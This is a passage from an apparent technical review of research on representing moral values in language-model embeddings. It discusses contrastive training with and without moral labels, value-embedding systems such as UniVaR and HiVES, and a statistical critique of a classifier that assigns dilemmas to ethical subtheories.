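Schramowski and colleagues suggest that BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century, since it learned from English books and Wikipedia. Their results also show that human scores depend on who is asked. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7 with the Darmstadt volunteers and 0.0 with the online group, and the model's score was −0.7. For "eating meat", the two groups' scores were 0.0 and 0.8, and the model's was −0.6. A human score of 0.0 on a yes-or-no question means that half the group said yes and half said no, so it reflects disagreement, although it looks like indifference on the scale.

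The scores depend on the text used to train the encoder. For the 2020 paper, the researchers retrained the older encoder on news from three periods, on books going back to 1510, and on a mixture of religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries. Marrying and becoming a good parent ranked near the top in news from 1987 and 1996–97 but lower in news from 2008–09, where going to work and to school ranked higher than before. Trusting strangers scored favourably after training on the religious and constitutional texts, but not after training on the books or news. Some phrases' scores changed even though the phrases never occurred in the texts, so it's unclear how much the shifts reflect what the writers approved of.

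Comparisons between languages give another reason for caution. Hämmerl and colleagues gave the questionnaire to models in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The scores differed between languages, but the differences did not match those between people in the countries for which they had survey data. Those surveys were also an imperfect standard, because they drew largely on educated, left-leaning people at universities.

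All these results come from an earlier stage of the field. Sentence encoders such as BERT produce embeddings and can't explain a verdict. Most later work has studied large generative models. Researchers can read these models' answers and, when the weights are public, examine their hidden states. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 open-weight models in six languages on four sets of moral problems. The models' verdicts differed substantially between languages, but the reasoning they gave was considerably more alike, which a single score from "do" to "don't" would not have shown.

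## Contrastive training with and without moral labels

A single direction from "do" to "don't" cannot separate fairness from loyalty, but other directions in the embedding space might. Park and colleagues checked whether an embedding space already groups moral texts by kind of moral concern, then tried to produce such groups by further training. They used contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. The choice of pairs largely determines what the embeddings represent. People can choose the pairs by moral label, or a program can generate them without reference to morality.

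### How the loss works

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, introduced the method that Park and colleagues used. Each text has one partner, and the other texts it is compared with are its negatives. Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −log( exp(p/τ) / (exp(p/τ) + exp(n₁/τ) + exp(n₂/τ) + …) )

Here p is the cosine similarity between the text and its partner, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the text's similarities with the negatives. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between these similarities.

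Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.6 with a single negative, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 16 and 12. The fraction is e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹²), or 0.982, so the loss is about 0.018 and training changes very little. If the negative also has a similarity of 0.8, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69, so training moves the text closer to its partner and further from the negative. With one negative, only the gap between the two similarities matters, so 0.3 and 0.1 would also give 0.018. At a higher temperature, training continues to widen the gap for longer. At 0.1, which Park and colleagues chose for their labelled training, similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.13.

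The unsupervised version of SimCSE pairs each sentence with itself. It passes the sentence through the network twice using dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero. Dropout removes different values each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly. These embeddings form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch supply the negatives. Gao and colleagues found that the embeddings collapse without dropout.

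This procedure doesn't use moral categories. If a batch contains two tweets that condemn betrayal, the loss treats each as a negative for the other and pushes them apart. It pushes harder on negatives that are already close, so it pushes two similar tweets about betrayal apart more strongly than a tweet about betrayal and one about the weather.

In supervised contrastive training, people decide which texts belong together. Gao and colleagues used sentence pairs that people had already labelled by logical relation. A sentence that follows from the first sentence in the pair is its partner, and one that contradicts it is a negative. Park and colleagues used moral labels instead.

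### Three spaces for the same tweets

The labels came from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the MeToo movement, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. The corpus divides each of the five foundations into a virtue and a vice, which gives ten labels: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Between three and eight people labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided which labels it received. A tweet could have several labels, and a tweet without a majority for any of them counted as non-moral.

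Park and colleagues used 90% of the tweets for training. For the supervised version, they built triples, each consisting of a reference tweet, a partner with the same labels and a negative. They chose negatives by two rules, each applied to half of the data. Suppose the reference tweet is labeled harm and betrayal. Under the "opposite" rule, the negative is a tweet about the corresponding virtues, care and loyalty. This teaches the model to separate virtue from vice within a foundation. Under the "outside" rule, the negative is a tweet from other foundations, such as one about cheating and purity. This teaches the model to separate the foundations from one another.

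They compared the embedding spaces of three models: an existing SimCSE model, unmodified, one they trained on the tweets without labels, and one they trained on the labelled triples. To check the spaces against something other than tweets, they used the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, which psychologists had compiled independently and which lists words for each of the ten virtues and vices. They embedded every word and used the k-means algorithm to divide the words into a chosen number of clusters.

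Two scores measure how well the words cluster. Cluster purity, which is unrelated to the purity foundation, is the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. If one cluster holds five care words and one harm word, and another holds three harm words and one care word, the score is 8/10. The silhouette coefficient compares each word's average distance to the other words in its cluster with its average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster. It approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

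| Embedding space | Number of clusters with the best silhouette | Purity with ten clusters | Silhouette with ten clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Trained without labels | 15 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Trained with labels | 9 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Before contrastive training, the space divided best into two clusters, which Park and colleagues connect with the direction from "do" to "don't" found in earlier work. After training with moral labels, the best number of clusters was nine, close to the ten labels in the dictionary. After training without labels, it was fifteen, the largest number they tried, and the clusters were hardly distinct. Even the best silhouette score was low, so the clusters overlapped considerably in all three spaces.

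The results for tweets were similar. Pairs of training tweets labelled fairness had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 before contrastive training, 0.25 after training without labels, and 0.78 after training with labels. In two-dimensional plots of held-out tweets, only training with labels produced recognisable groups, with virtues on one side and vices on the other.

Park and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each space to predict the ten moral labels and "non-moral". They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed labels and false alarms, and averaged the result over the eleven labels. Contrastive training with labels raised the score from 39.4 to 56.7 out of 100, while training without them lowered it to 36.2. Betrayal showed one of the largest differences, at 16.8 without labels and 51.0 with them. A BERT model trained directly on the labels, with no contrastive step,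 classified better than all three, at 62.2.

### Whether self-supervision is really insufficient

Park and colleagues concluded that training on text without human labels (self-supervision) is not enough to capture a plurality of moral concerns. Comparing the embedding space before contrastive training with the space after training on moral labels best supports this, because both used the same starting model. Training on the tweets and their moral labels raised cluster purity from 0.56 to 0.71.

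The unlabelled result is harder to interpret because that run began from a different model. The untouched space was the supervised version of SimCSE, which had already been trained on human labels for logical relations. The unlabelled run started from the unsupervised version, and Park and colleagues did not report how well that version grouped the words before training. The drop from 0.56 to 0.45 may come partly from the starting model. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop, since the unlabelled run used 29,147 examples and the labelled run only 5,304.

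The dropout method also does little to group tweets by foundation, since it pushes apart any two different tweets. Its failure shows that this objective doesn't produce moral clusters from about 29,000 tweets. Self-supervision includes many other objectives, such as the next-word prediction used to train language models. To predict how a moral argument continues, a model may need to distinguish concerns that the dropout method leaves mixed together.

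A purity of 0.56 also shows that the untouched space contained a good deal of information about the foundations. With two clusters its purity was 0.30, which by Park and colleagues' formula means that no single label covered more than 30% of the dictionary. Dividing the words at random into ten large groups would therefore have scored at most slightly above 0.30. The test is easy, though, because the dictionary consists of words chosen for their connection to a foundation. Recognising disloyalty in a story that never names it would take more than the knowledge of vocabulary needed to put "traitor" near "disloyal". But clustering can also miss information that a probe would find, because it picks up only the differences that dominate the space.

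Park and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often disagreed about the labels and that majority labels suppress minority views. The majority rule is particularly awkward for a study of pluralism, because a tweet counts as non-moral when no label has a majority. If three people read a tweet and one sees loyalty, another fairness and the third authority, the tweet is recorded as having no moral content.

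Topics may explain some of the clusters. In the labelled space, care and purity tweets were fairly similar (0.50 on average), although no training rule paired them. Park and colleagues found the word "god" in both groups, especially in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets were also similar (0.51) and shared the words "Obama" and "protest". A model could reduce its loss by learning that tweets about protests tend to have certain labels. This shortcut would also have worked on the test tweets, which came from the same seven subjects as the training tweets. Training on six subjects and testing on the seventh would have better checked whether the model relied on topics.

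But topics can't be the whole explanation. In the untouched space, which had no moral training on these tweets, the dictionary words for betrayal and subversion already had an average cosine of 0.33, the highest for any two of the ten labels. Betraying a group and defying its leaders are related ideas, and the labelled training seems to have strengthened their existing similarity.

The study also covers only one dataset, one family of encoders and one list of moral concerns. Within those limits, it is good evidence that labels can reorganise an embedding space around the foundations. Aijaz and colleagues' criticism that the system relies only on latent structure therefore doesn't apply to the version trained with labels.

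### The same comparison with images

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, compared training with and without moral labels on images and their captions. They started from CLIP, a model that uses a contrastive loss to place each image near its own caption. In what they call the implicit setting, they trained CLIP further on morally charged images and captions with its usual loss and no moral labels. In the explicit setting, they added a term to the loss that makes the similarity between an image and a caption match the overlap between their moral labels:

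moral similarity = 2 × (number of shared labels / number of different labels on the two together) − 1

The target is 1 if an image and a caption have identical labels and −1 if they share none. If the image has the labels care and loyalty and the caption has only care, they share one label out of two, so the target is 0. The term compares only items from different image-caption pairs. A photograph of someone feeding a dog and the caption "a nurse holds a patient's hand" could therefore move closer together if both are labeled care, although they have little else in common.

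Condez and colleagues measured the result by taking each test item as a query and ranking the others by similarity. An item counted as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The score, mean average precision, is high when relevant items appear near the top. A random order would score well above zero, because common labels often match by chance.

| Training | Image search | Text search |
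|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| Moral images, no labels | 43.0 | 41.1 |
| No moral loss, but images and captions swapped by label | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Moral labels in the loss, best version | 71.7 | 61.8 |

Condez and colleagues interpret the gains without explicit supervision as a sign of latent moral structure. For images, training without labels added less than one point, about the size of the standard error. The much larger gain, to 53.8, came from a variant that exchanged images and captions between examples with matching moral labels. They class this variant as implicit because its loss contains no moral term, but the labels determined which images and captions were paired. This suggests that moral categories supplied through the pairs can change what the model learns while being almost invisible in a description of the loss.

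Condez and colleagues also divided the average similarity of items that share a label by the average similarity of items that don't. For text, this ratio was better after training without labels (1.15) than with the moral loss (at most 1.08). The ratio depends on the overall level of similarity as well as on how well the items are grouped, so it doesn't overturn the search results. But it shows that the size of the moral loss's benefit, and in this case its direction, depends on the score used.

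When the query was a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white pictures. The explicit version returned pictures of a person with a dog, people working together, two people talking and a thoughtful-looking serviceman. These counted as successes because they all shared moral labels with the handshake. But the handshake may have mattered because it sealed an agreement, for example, and a viewer would learn little about that from the picture with the dog.

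People had rated only one of the three image collections, which supplied 2,401 of the 15,000 training images. Condez and colleagues trained a classifier on that collection and used it to label the rest. They then asked people to label 200 images and compared the majority's answers with the classifier's. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.45 for care and 0.02 for authority. A model that learned "authority" from this classifier may therefore have learned something that few people would call authority. The search scores are more trustworthy than the training labels because they used queries from the images that people had rated.

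Condez and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' result as agreeing with theirs, and the two results do agree. Both experiments are also limited because they train and score by the same five foundations, so a space organised in any other way would score lower.

### Pairing answers by who gave them

UniVaR makes its training pairs without labelling any answer with a value. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, wanted to embed the values a language model expresses without restricting them to the few dimensions of a typical survey. They assumed that a model's values stay the same from one answer to the next, while the topic and wording change. Two sets of answers from the same model should then share little besides the model's values.

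They started with 87 values from established surveys and theories, such as individualism versus collectivism, and had language models write questions that would bring out each one. Removing irrelevant questions left 4,296, and adding four paraphrases of each raised the total to 21,480. They translated the questions into 25 languages, collected answers from language models and translated the answers back into English, which produced about a million question-and-answer pairs.

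Each training pair consists of two sets of questions and answers from the same model in the same language. Training makes the embedding of one set as informative as possible about the embedding of the other. The procedure treats ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as two sources with different values, because earlier studies found that models express different values in different languages. If the two had the same values, the training would still reward embeddings that distinguish them.

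That is a problem because sources differ in more than their values. One model may give longer answers or hedge more often, and English translated from Korean carries different traces than English translated from French. These features persist across a source's answers, just as its values do. Cahyawijaya and colleagues translated and paraphrased the texts to reduce such traces, but in their mathematical account of the method they accept that some irrelevant shared information will remain. In the project's code repository, they describe UniVaR as less affected by writing style, common words and the artefacts of translation.

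Their main test, value identification, is to identify which model and language produced an answer. Random guessing would be right 0.78% of the time. Comparing each answer with the most similar answers from known sources gave 20.4% accuracy with UniVaR and 4.0% with the best ordinary embedding. A linear probe gave 18.7% and 11.8%. UniVaR's accuracy was therefore about five times as high when the test relied on distances, but only about 1.6 times as high with the probe. Ordinary embeddings already contained much of the information about the source, and UniVaR's training made it affect the distances between answers more.

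However, UniVaR could recognise a source by its style without identifying its values, just as a reader might recognise a columnist by their short sentences without learning their politics. A high score would be better evidence about values if UniVaR could also match two sources that differ in style but answer moral questions the same way. The value theories affect UniVaR only through the questions, so its structure comes from differences between models rather than from labels for care, fairness or duty. It is an example of contrastive training without moral labels, but it doesn't show that moral categories emerge without them.

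### Labels arranged as a tree

In a list of ten labels, kindness and compassion count as either the same or completely different. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) arranges values in hierarchies so that two labels can be partly alike. Its embedding space, HiVES, is part of a larger system that finds values in text, measures how strongly a text expresses them and steers language models towards them.

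HiVES combines four schemes. Two come from psychology: moral foundations and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers motives such as security, achievement and benevolence. The other two are a classification of human rights and Ross's list of prima facie duties, which comes from ethical theory.

Each text's label is a path through one of these hierarchies. In Schwartz's scheme, the path for a text about rescuing a neighbour might go from self-transcendence to benevolence to caring. The label also has a direction, which records whether the text supports or opposes the value. Seven language models vote on which branch to take at each level. A branch wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an added option, and people decide any cases that are still unresolved.

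People supplied the categories and their definitions, while language models did most of the sorting. This result is ambiguous for the wider dispute. The training gives HiVES explicit normative structure, but the models that voted could apply the categories once they had the definitions, so they must have already encoded a good deal of relevant knowledge.

In the first stage of training, the contrastive loss is computed separately for each level of the hierarchy. Two texts are partners at a level if their paths agree down to that level and they have the same direction. For a hierarchy with V levels, the overall loss is the average:

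L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_V) / V

Suppose text A supports caring and its batch contains three related texts. B also supports caring. C supports dependability, the other branch of benevolence, and D supports tolerance, which belongs to a different part of self-transcendence. At the top level, B, C and D are all partners of A, with a weight of 1/3 each. At the middle level, only B and C are partners, with 1/2 each, and at the lowest level B is the only partner. Averaged over the three levels, B has a weight of 0.61, C 0.28 and D 0.11. All three move towards A, but B has the strongest pull because its label is the most similar to A's.

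This stage works within each scheme, so it does not connect Schwartz's benevolence with Ross's duty of beneficence. To connect the schemes, Kim and colleagues computed ordinary embeddings for the texts from all four and grouped them into about 500 clusters. GPT-4.1 then summarised typical examples from each cluster in one sentence. After removing small clusters and near-duplicates, Kim and colleagues had 274 sentences, which they call cross-theory anchors. Examples include telling a lie to protect someone's feelings and stealing food for a hungry person.

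The second stage adds two more contrastive terms to the loss. One term pulls each text towards its own anchor and away from the other anchors. The second term does the same with theory-level anchors. Texts that started in different schemes can then end up close together if they share a situation. The first stage ran for 450,000 training steps and the second for 50,000.

Because the anchors come from ordinary embeddings, they can miss distinctions that matter in an ethical theory. One cluster contained a spell that heals a billion people but requires the sacrifice of one person, someone giving their own life to save children from a burning church, and a player sacrificing teammates to win a game. GPT-4.1 summarised these as "Sacrificing someone to save others." To a deontologist, giving your own life is different from taking someone else's, but the anchor pulls these situations together because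 they sound alike. The hierarchical loss still applies during the second stage and could keep them apart if their labels differ, but it would have to overcome the anchor's pull.

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR and with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the general-purpose model from which they had trained HiVES. They used three scores:

- **Ranking accuracy** checks whether texts with closer labels in the hierarchy also have more similar embeddings.
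- **Similarity correlation** compares each pair's cosine with a number that gives one point for every level the two labels share and half a point for the same direction.
- **Orthogonality** checks whether the directions for different values are close to right angles.

HiVES outperformed Qwen and UniVaR by over 20% in ranking accuracy and over 50% in similarity correlation. Its value directions were also closer to perpendicular to one another, both for Schwartz's values and for the moral foundations. All three scores use the kind of labels that HiVES learned from, whereas Qwen was not trained on this value hierarchy and UniVaR was trained to recognise sources. The comparison therefore shows that HiVES's training achieved its purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that HiVES represents values better in general.

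Under the ranking score, a text that supports caring should be closer to one that opposes caring than to one that supports dependability. The first training stage has the opposite effect. It never pairs a text that supports a value with one that opposes a value, so it pushes the two caring texts apart and draws the caring and dependability texts together. Both arrangements are reasonable, so a model's score depends on which one the designers choose. Someone who wants to find every text about caring would put praise and condemnation of it together, while someone who wants to know what a writer values would keep them apart.

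A test on survey answers came closer to an independent check. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for demographic groups from 5% of the data, then prompted language models with the profiles to predict each group's most likely answers. Compared with prompts that named only the group, the profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. HiVES determined how relevant each answer was to each value, but the profiles also depended on separate scores for how strongly the answers expressed those values, so the embedding accounts for only part of the gain. Kim and colleagues also trained a small network to feed HiVES embeddings directly into Qwen3-32B in place of written instructions, but this had only a weak effect on the values in the model's answers.

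## Adding ethical-theory features to text embeddings

Aijaz and colleagues used a classifier to match a moral dilemma to one of 15 ethical subtheories, such as preference utilitarianism or Stoic virtue ethics. Unlike contrastive training, which changes the embedding space, their method left the text embeddings unchanged and gave the classifier extra inputs alongside them, including scores for ethical theories. They then removed these inputs to see how much worse the classifier did.

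### From a story to a row of inputs

The benchmark contains 450 dilemmas in ordinary prose. Each of the three main theories has five subtheories, and each subtheory has 30 dilemmas. Aijaz and colleagues took some of the dilemmas from an existing dataset and had the language model DeepSeek V3 write others to fit a particular subtheory.

DeepSeek also gave each case its three theory scores, which Aijaz and colleagues call normative priors. They chose DeepSeek because it agreed most closely with human annotators, and they treated its scores as ground truth.

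Suppose the case of the hospital receptionist scores 0.25 for consequentialism, 0.25 for virtue ethics and 0.5 for deontology. The system computes several further inputs from these numbers. Deontology is the leading theory, its lead is 0.25, and its score is twice the next one. Another input is entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread:

H = −(0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits

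Aijaz and colleagues take high entropy as a sign that several theories overlap in a case, and low entropy as a sign that one dominates. With three theories, entropy is highest when each scores a third, at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A case with scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 has an entropy of 0.57 bits.

These scores don't show what each theory implies about a case. A consequentialist could approve of the receptionist's silence because a visit would upset the daughter, or condemn it because a visit would comfort her, and the score would be 0.25 either way. Because the scores must sum to 1, they also can't show how relevant the theories are overall. If all three are equally relevant, each scores a third, whether they are highly relevant or barely relevant.

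Three sentence encoders turn the text itself into vectors of 384, 768 and 768 numbers, which are joined end to end into an embedding of 1,920 numbers. One encoder accepts only short texts, so it receives a summary of the case.

Other inputs describe the context: how severe, long-lasting and useful the consequences were, what the agent intended, and which principles the act upheld or violated. For the receptionist, the intention might be "protective" and the principle upheld "confidentiality". Each feature has a fixed list of possible values, with a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for the others.

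Three classifiers take the combined inputs. A random forest trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A linear support vector machine separates the subtheories with flat boundaries. A second XGBoost model then combines the three sets of predictions, a method called stacking, to produce a probability for each of the 15 subtheories.

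### What the extra inputs added

The full system chose the right subtheory in 88.89% of test cases, compared with about 7% expected from random guessing. Aijaz and colleagues then ran the system without the normative priors, without the context, and without either. In the table, "priors" includes the entropy and the other numbers computed from the three scores.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Correct answers, if there were 90 test cases |
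|---|---|---|
| Text, context and priors | 88.89% | 80 |
| Text and context | 85.56% | 77 |
| Text and priors | 81.11% | 73 |
| Text alone | 77.78% | 70 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all match whole numbers out of 90. Ninety cases would be a fifth of the benchmark, a common share to hold back for testing. The percentages also match counts out of all 450 cases, but then every count would be a multiple of five by coincidence.

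On this reading, the classifier gave three more correct answers with the priors and seven more with the context, whether or not it also had the other. Aijaz and colleagues concluded that both add structure that the language of a case doesn't provide.

A net gain of three correct answers is too small to be statistically significant under McNemar's exact test, which compares two classifiers on the same cases. The test counts only the cases that exactly one classifier gets right. If the priors made no real difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either classifier. The result most favourable to the priors is that they corrected three answers and spoiled none. The probability of a split at least that lopsided is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Any other split with the same net gain gives a higher probability, such as 0.45 if the priors corrected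 five answers and spoiled two.

The evidence that the context helps is stronger. If it corrected seven answers and made none wrong, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. With eight corrected and one made wrong it is 0.039, and with nine and two it is 0.065. The gain is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if the context made at most one correct answer wrong. The combined gain of ten from the context and priors would be significant even if they made five wrong.

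The priors may still help, but ninety cases are too few to tell a small benefit from chance. With twice as many cases, the same percentage gain and no spoiled answers would give a split of six to none and a probability of 0.03. The test set is also too small to establish that context matters more than the priors, since the difference of four answers gives a probability of 0.125 at best. Removing any one of the three encoders lowered accuracy by one or two answers. Aijaz and colleagues took this as support for using all three, but these differences are also too small to tell from chance.

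In an older ablation, *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) also found that facts about the context helped to detect moral foundations in tweets. Adding background knowledge about the people and things mentioned in a tweet raised the F-score from 66.1 to 70.7 for fairness, from 47.2 to 50.3 for loyalty and from 81.2 to 82.3 for care. Then adding a dictionary of moral words made almost no difference. The dictionary is much cruder than scores for ethical theories, but the result suggests that extra inputs may improve a classifier by supplying missing facts rather than moral categories.

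### Whether the inputs give away the answer

The most serious problem with the design is that DeepSeek both writes the dilemmas and scores them. If it writes a dilemma to fit Stoic virtue ethics, it will probably include features it associates with Stoicism, such as someone staying calm when insulted. It can then recognise those features when it scores the dilemma. As a result, the prior may reflect how DeepSeek writes Stoic stories, which would be of little use for a dilemma from someone's life.

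The context features can also nearly reveal the label. Listing obedience to God among the upheld principles, for example, would nearly identify a case as divine command theory, which holds that acts are right because God commands them. Divine command theory and Ross's prima facie duties were the only subtheories that the system never confused with any other. Wording alone may explain both results. A fairer test would have people fill in the context features without knowing the label.

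An earlier project suggests how well a classifier can identify the ethical theory from the text alone. *Embedding morality in AI systems* (Goel, 2025), a student project at the Indian university IIIT-Delhi, also used 450 scenarios and 15 subtheories. Goel later became one of Aijaz's co-authors. The scenarios were "specifically designed to elicit" responses that fit each theory. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, identified the exact subtheory in 67 of 90 cases (74.44%) and the main theory in all 90.

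If the 2026 benchmark is similar, the priors could have helped only a little. The three scores for the main theories mostly indicate which main theory is involved, which the classifier could already infer from the text. The remaining errors would be between subtheories of the same main theory, such as act and preference utilitarianism, where Aijaz and colleagues did find most of the confusion. Goel also found that a linear model using the text explained 58% of the variation in the three scores, so much of what the priors add is already in the wording.

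The 100% figure also fits badly with the benchmark's purpose. Aijaz and colleagues want to represent cases that lie between theories, as real moral problems often do. A simple classifier shouldn't be able to identify a single main theory every time in such cases. In the hospital case, for instance, no single label would be correct.

The context features also have no settled meaning. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) used the same kinds of features to judge loan and university admissions decisions, but it treated intention as a feature of deontology and principles upheld or violated as a feature of virtue ethics. The system with 15 subtheories assigns intention to virtue ethics and principles to deontology. Either assignment is defensible, since Kant and virtue ethicists both care about motives, so the design is wrong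 to assume that each feature belongs to one theory.

The admissions example also shows that a feature can measure something very different from the idea it is named after. "Intention" was the average of the rating given to the applicant's statement of purpose and a number for research experience. But the act being judged was the university's decision, so a deontologist would want to know the university's intention.

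The theory weights had a clearer role in that earlier system. A user could set them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a mainly consequentialist approach, or to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for a version of medical ethics that gives most weight to duties. The system multiplied the features by these weights, added up the results, and used the total to classify a decision as right, wrong or morally grey, so changing the weights could change the verdict.

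In the system with 15 subtheories, the scores only help to choose a label. If the output for the hospital case is "Kantian ethics", the system has neither judged whether the receptionist acted rightly nor derived anything from Kant's principles. This task is very different from the norm problem that Kierans and colleagues describe, in which a system must reach a judgement and justify it from a theory. Higher accuracy is evidence that the inputs help the system name theories, but it is at most weak evidence about moral reasoning.

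### Uncertainty and pluralism

Aijaz and colleagues also used the classifier's uncertainty to study pluralism. The entropy of its probabilities for the 15 subtheories averaged 1.66 before temperature scaling and 0.61 after.

Temperature scaling makes a set of probabilities more or less concentrated by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. Aijaz and colleagues set T to 0.6, which makes large probabilities larger and small ones smaller. Suppose the classifier gives three subtheories probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Scaling changes them to about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19, and the entropy falls from 1.5 to 1.35 bits. The same subtheory still ranks first, and scaling adds no information about the case. A lower T would have reduced the entropy further. The drop from 1.66 to 0.61 therefore results from the chosen temperature and doesn't show that normative structure made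 the cases less ambiguous.

Scaling can correct an underconfident classifier, which is right more often than its probabilities suggest. Aijaz and colleagues report that the system was right in 89% of all cases, although only about 15% of cases had a top probability above 70%. They also found that accuracy rose with confidence, so the probabilities help indicate when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

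It is harder to treat the same probabilities as a measure of moral ambiguity. With 90 cases held back for testing, the classifier would have had only about 24 training examples per subtheory. It often confused Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics. These traditions overlap, but a philosopher might easily separate them in cases where the classifier had too few training examples to do so. Comparing the classifier's entropy with philosophers' disagreement on the same cases would help show whether its uncertainty comes from moral ambiguity or from too little training data. The distinction matters less for one use that Aijaz and colleagues suggest, sending uncertain cases to a person, because a person should probably look at them either way.

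The paper's conclusion argues, oddly, that normative and contextual information is necessary because the model "behaves pluralistically when left with merely semantic embeddings". If the aim is to represent several theories at once, that sounds like a reason to use embeddings alone. Presumably the point is that the classifier spread its probabilities too widely to choose well, but then pluralism and poor classification are hard to distinguish.

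### Ethical theories or moral values

Aijaz and colleagues argue that a binary verdict or a single score gives too little explanation to support accountability. Someone who challenges a decision needs to know which facts counted and which theory made them count. This need is their strongest reason for preferring theories to values. If a system reports that the hospital case involves care and authority, the father learns which concerns are present, but if it reports that the decision rests on a duty of confidentiality, he can ask whether the duty has exceptions or whether his daughter has waived it.

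Ethical theories also provide ways to combine considerations. Unlike a list of values, act consequentialism determines, at least in principle, what to do when care and authority conflict. The three scores don't capture this advantage because they record how closely a case is associated with each theory but leave out the theory's method for reaching a verdict. A score of 0.5 for deontology doesn't identify a duty that anyone could question, so it is closer to a value label than one would expect from the argument for using theories.

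Their criticism that Park and colleagues rely only on latent semantic structure is too broad, because the main system also learned from human labels. Those labels named moral foundations, so the embedding space had some explicit structure but lacked ethical theory. Training would place two tweets labelled "care" close together even if one appealed to consequences and the other to a duty.

The normative priors are open to the reverse criticism. Two deontological cases could have the same three scores even if one concerns loyalty to a friend and the other respect for a court. A direct comparison would run the same classifier with foundation labels in some runs and theory scores in others. If both raised accuracy by a similar amount, the benefit would come from extra annotation and wouldn't support using ethical theories in particular. It would also help to use a task other than naming subtheories,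 which favours theory scores from the start.

Aijaz and colleagues also judge ETHICS, a widely used set of moral examples, too hastily. They say that it does not consider normative classifications at all and only labels cases as acceptable or unacceptable. Its labels are mostly verdicts, but the dataset has separate parts for justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and other researchers have used those categories to study how models apply different theories.

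The paper acknowledges several limits of its system. The benchmark is small and evenly balanced, unlike the problems people face in life. The priors come from a language model and may carry its biases, even though people checked them. The 15 subtheories reflect mainstream philosophy and leave out other traditions. When theories conflict, the system picks the label with the highest probability without resolving the conflict.

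### Theory scores from similarity

*Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) computed theory scores from embeddings and word lists rather than from a language model's judgement. Three language models answered each of three dilemmas ten times, giving 90 answers. One dilemma was whether to disclose that someone has a contagious disease.

For each of eleven ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, care ethics and justice, Mahajan wrote three to five standard sentences. A program embedded every sentence of an answer and measured its cosine similarity to these. It also counted words associated with each framework. The score for a framework is then

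vᵢ = sᵢ + 0.4dᵢ

where sᵢ is the similarity score and dᵢ the dictionary score. A framework with a similarity score of 0.5 and a dictionary score of 0.3 gets 0.5 + 0.12, or 0.62. Dividing each score by the total for all eleven makes them sum to 1.

The answers formed three clusters, which Mahajan describes as rule-based, balanced and pragmatic. Removing the dictionary changed the clusters considerably. Agreement between the old and new clusters was 0.475, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The silhouette score fell from 0.665 to 0.400. Mahajan concludes that the embeddings alone carry enough ethical information to reveal the clusters.

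That conclusion only partly conflicts with the one Aijaz and colleagues reach. Even without the dictionary, a person had chosen the eleven frameworks and written the sentences that define them. The embeddings supplied the similarities, and one of the three encoders in the system with 15 subtheories was the same model that Mahajan used. Similarity to a sentence about duty may also reflect little more than shared vocabulary. An answer such as "I have no duty to keep this secret" could score well for deontology even though it rejects the duty. The clusters also corresponded partly to the three language models, so some of the apparent differences in moral style may be differences in writing style.

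### Tuning the names of theories

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, changed the embeddings of the theories' names but not those of the cases. They wanted to bring an outlying model's judgments closer to the models' collective judgment of what deontology or utilitarianism implies.

The data were 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised each post. Several language models then scored, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the writer's behaviour was under each of the five categories from ETHICS. The scoring prompt defined each category in a sentence.

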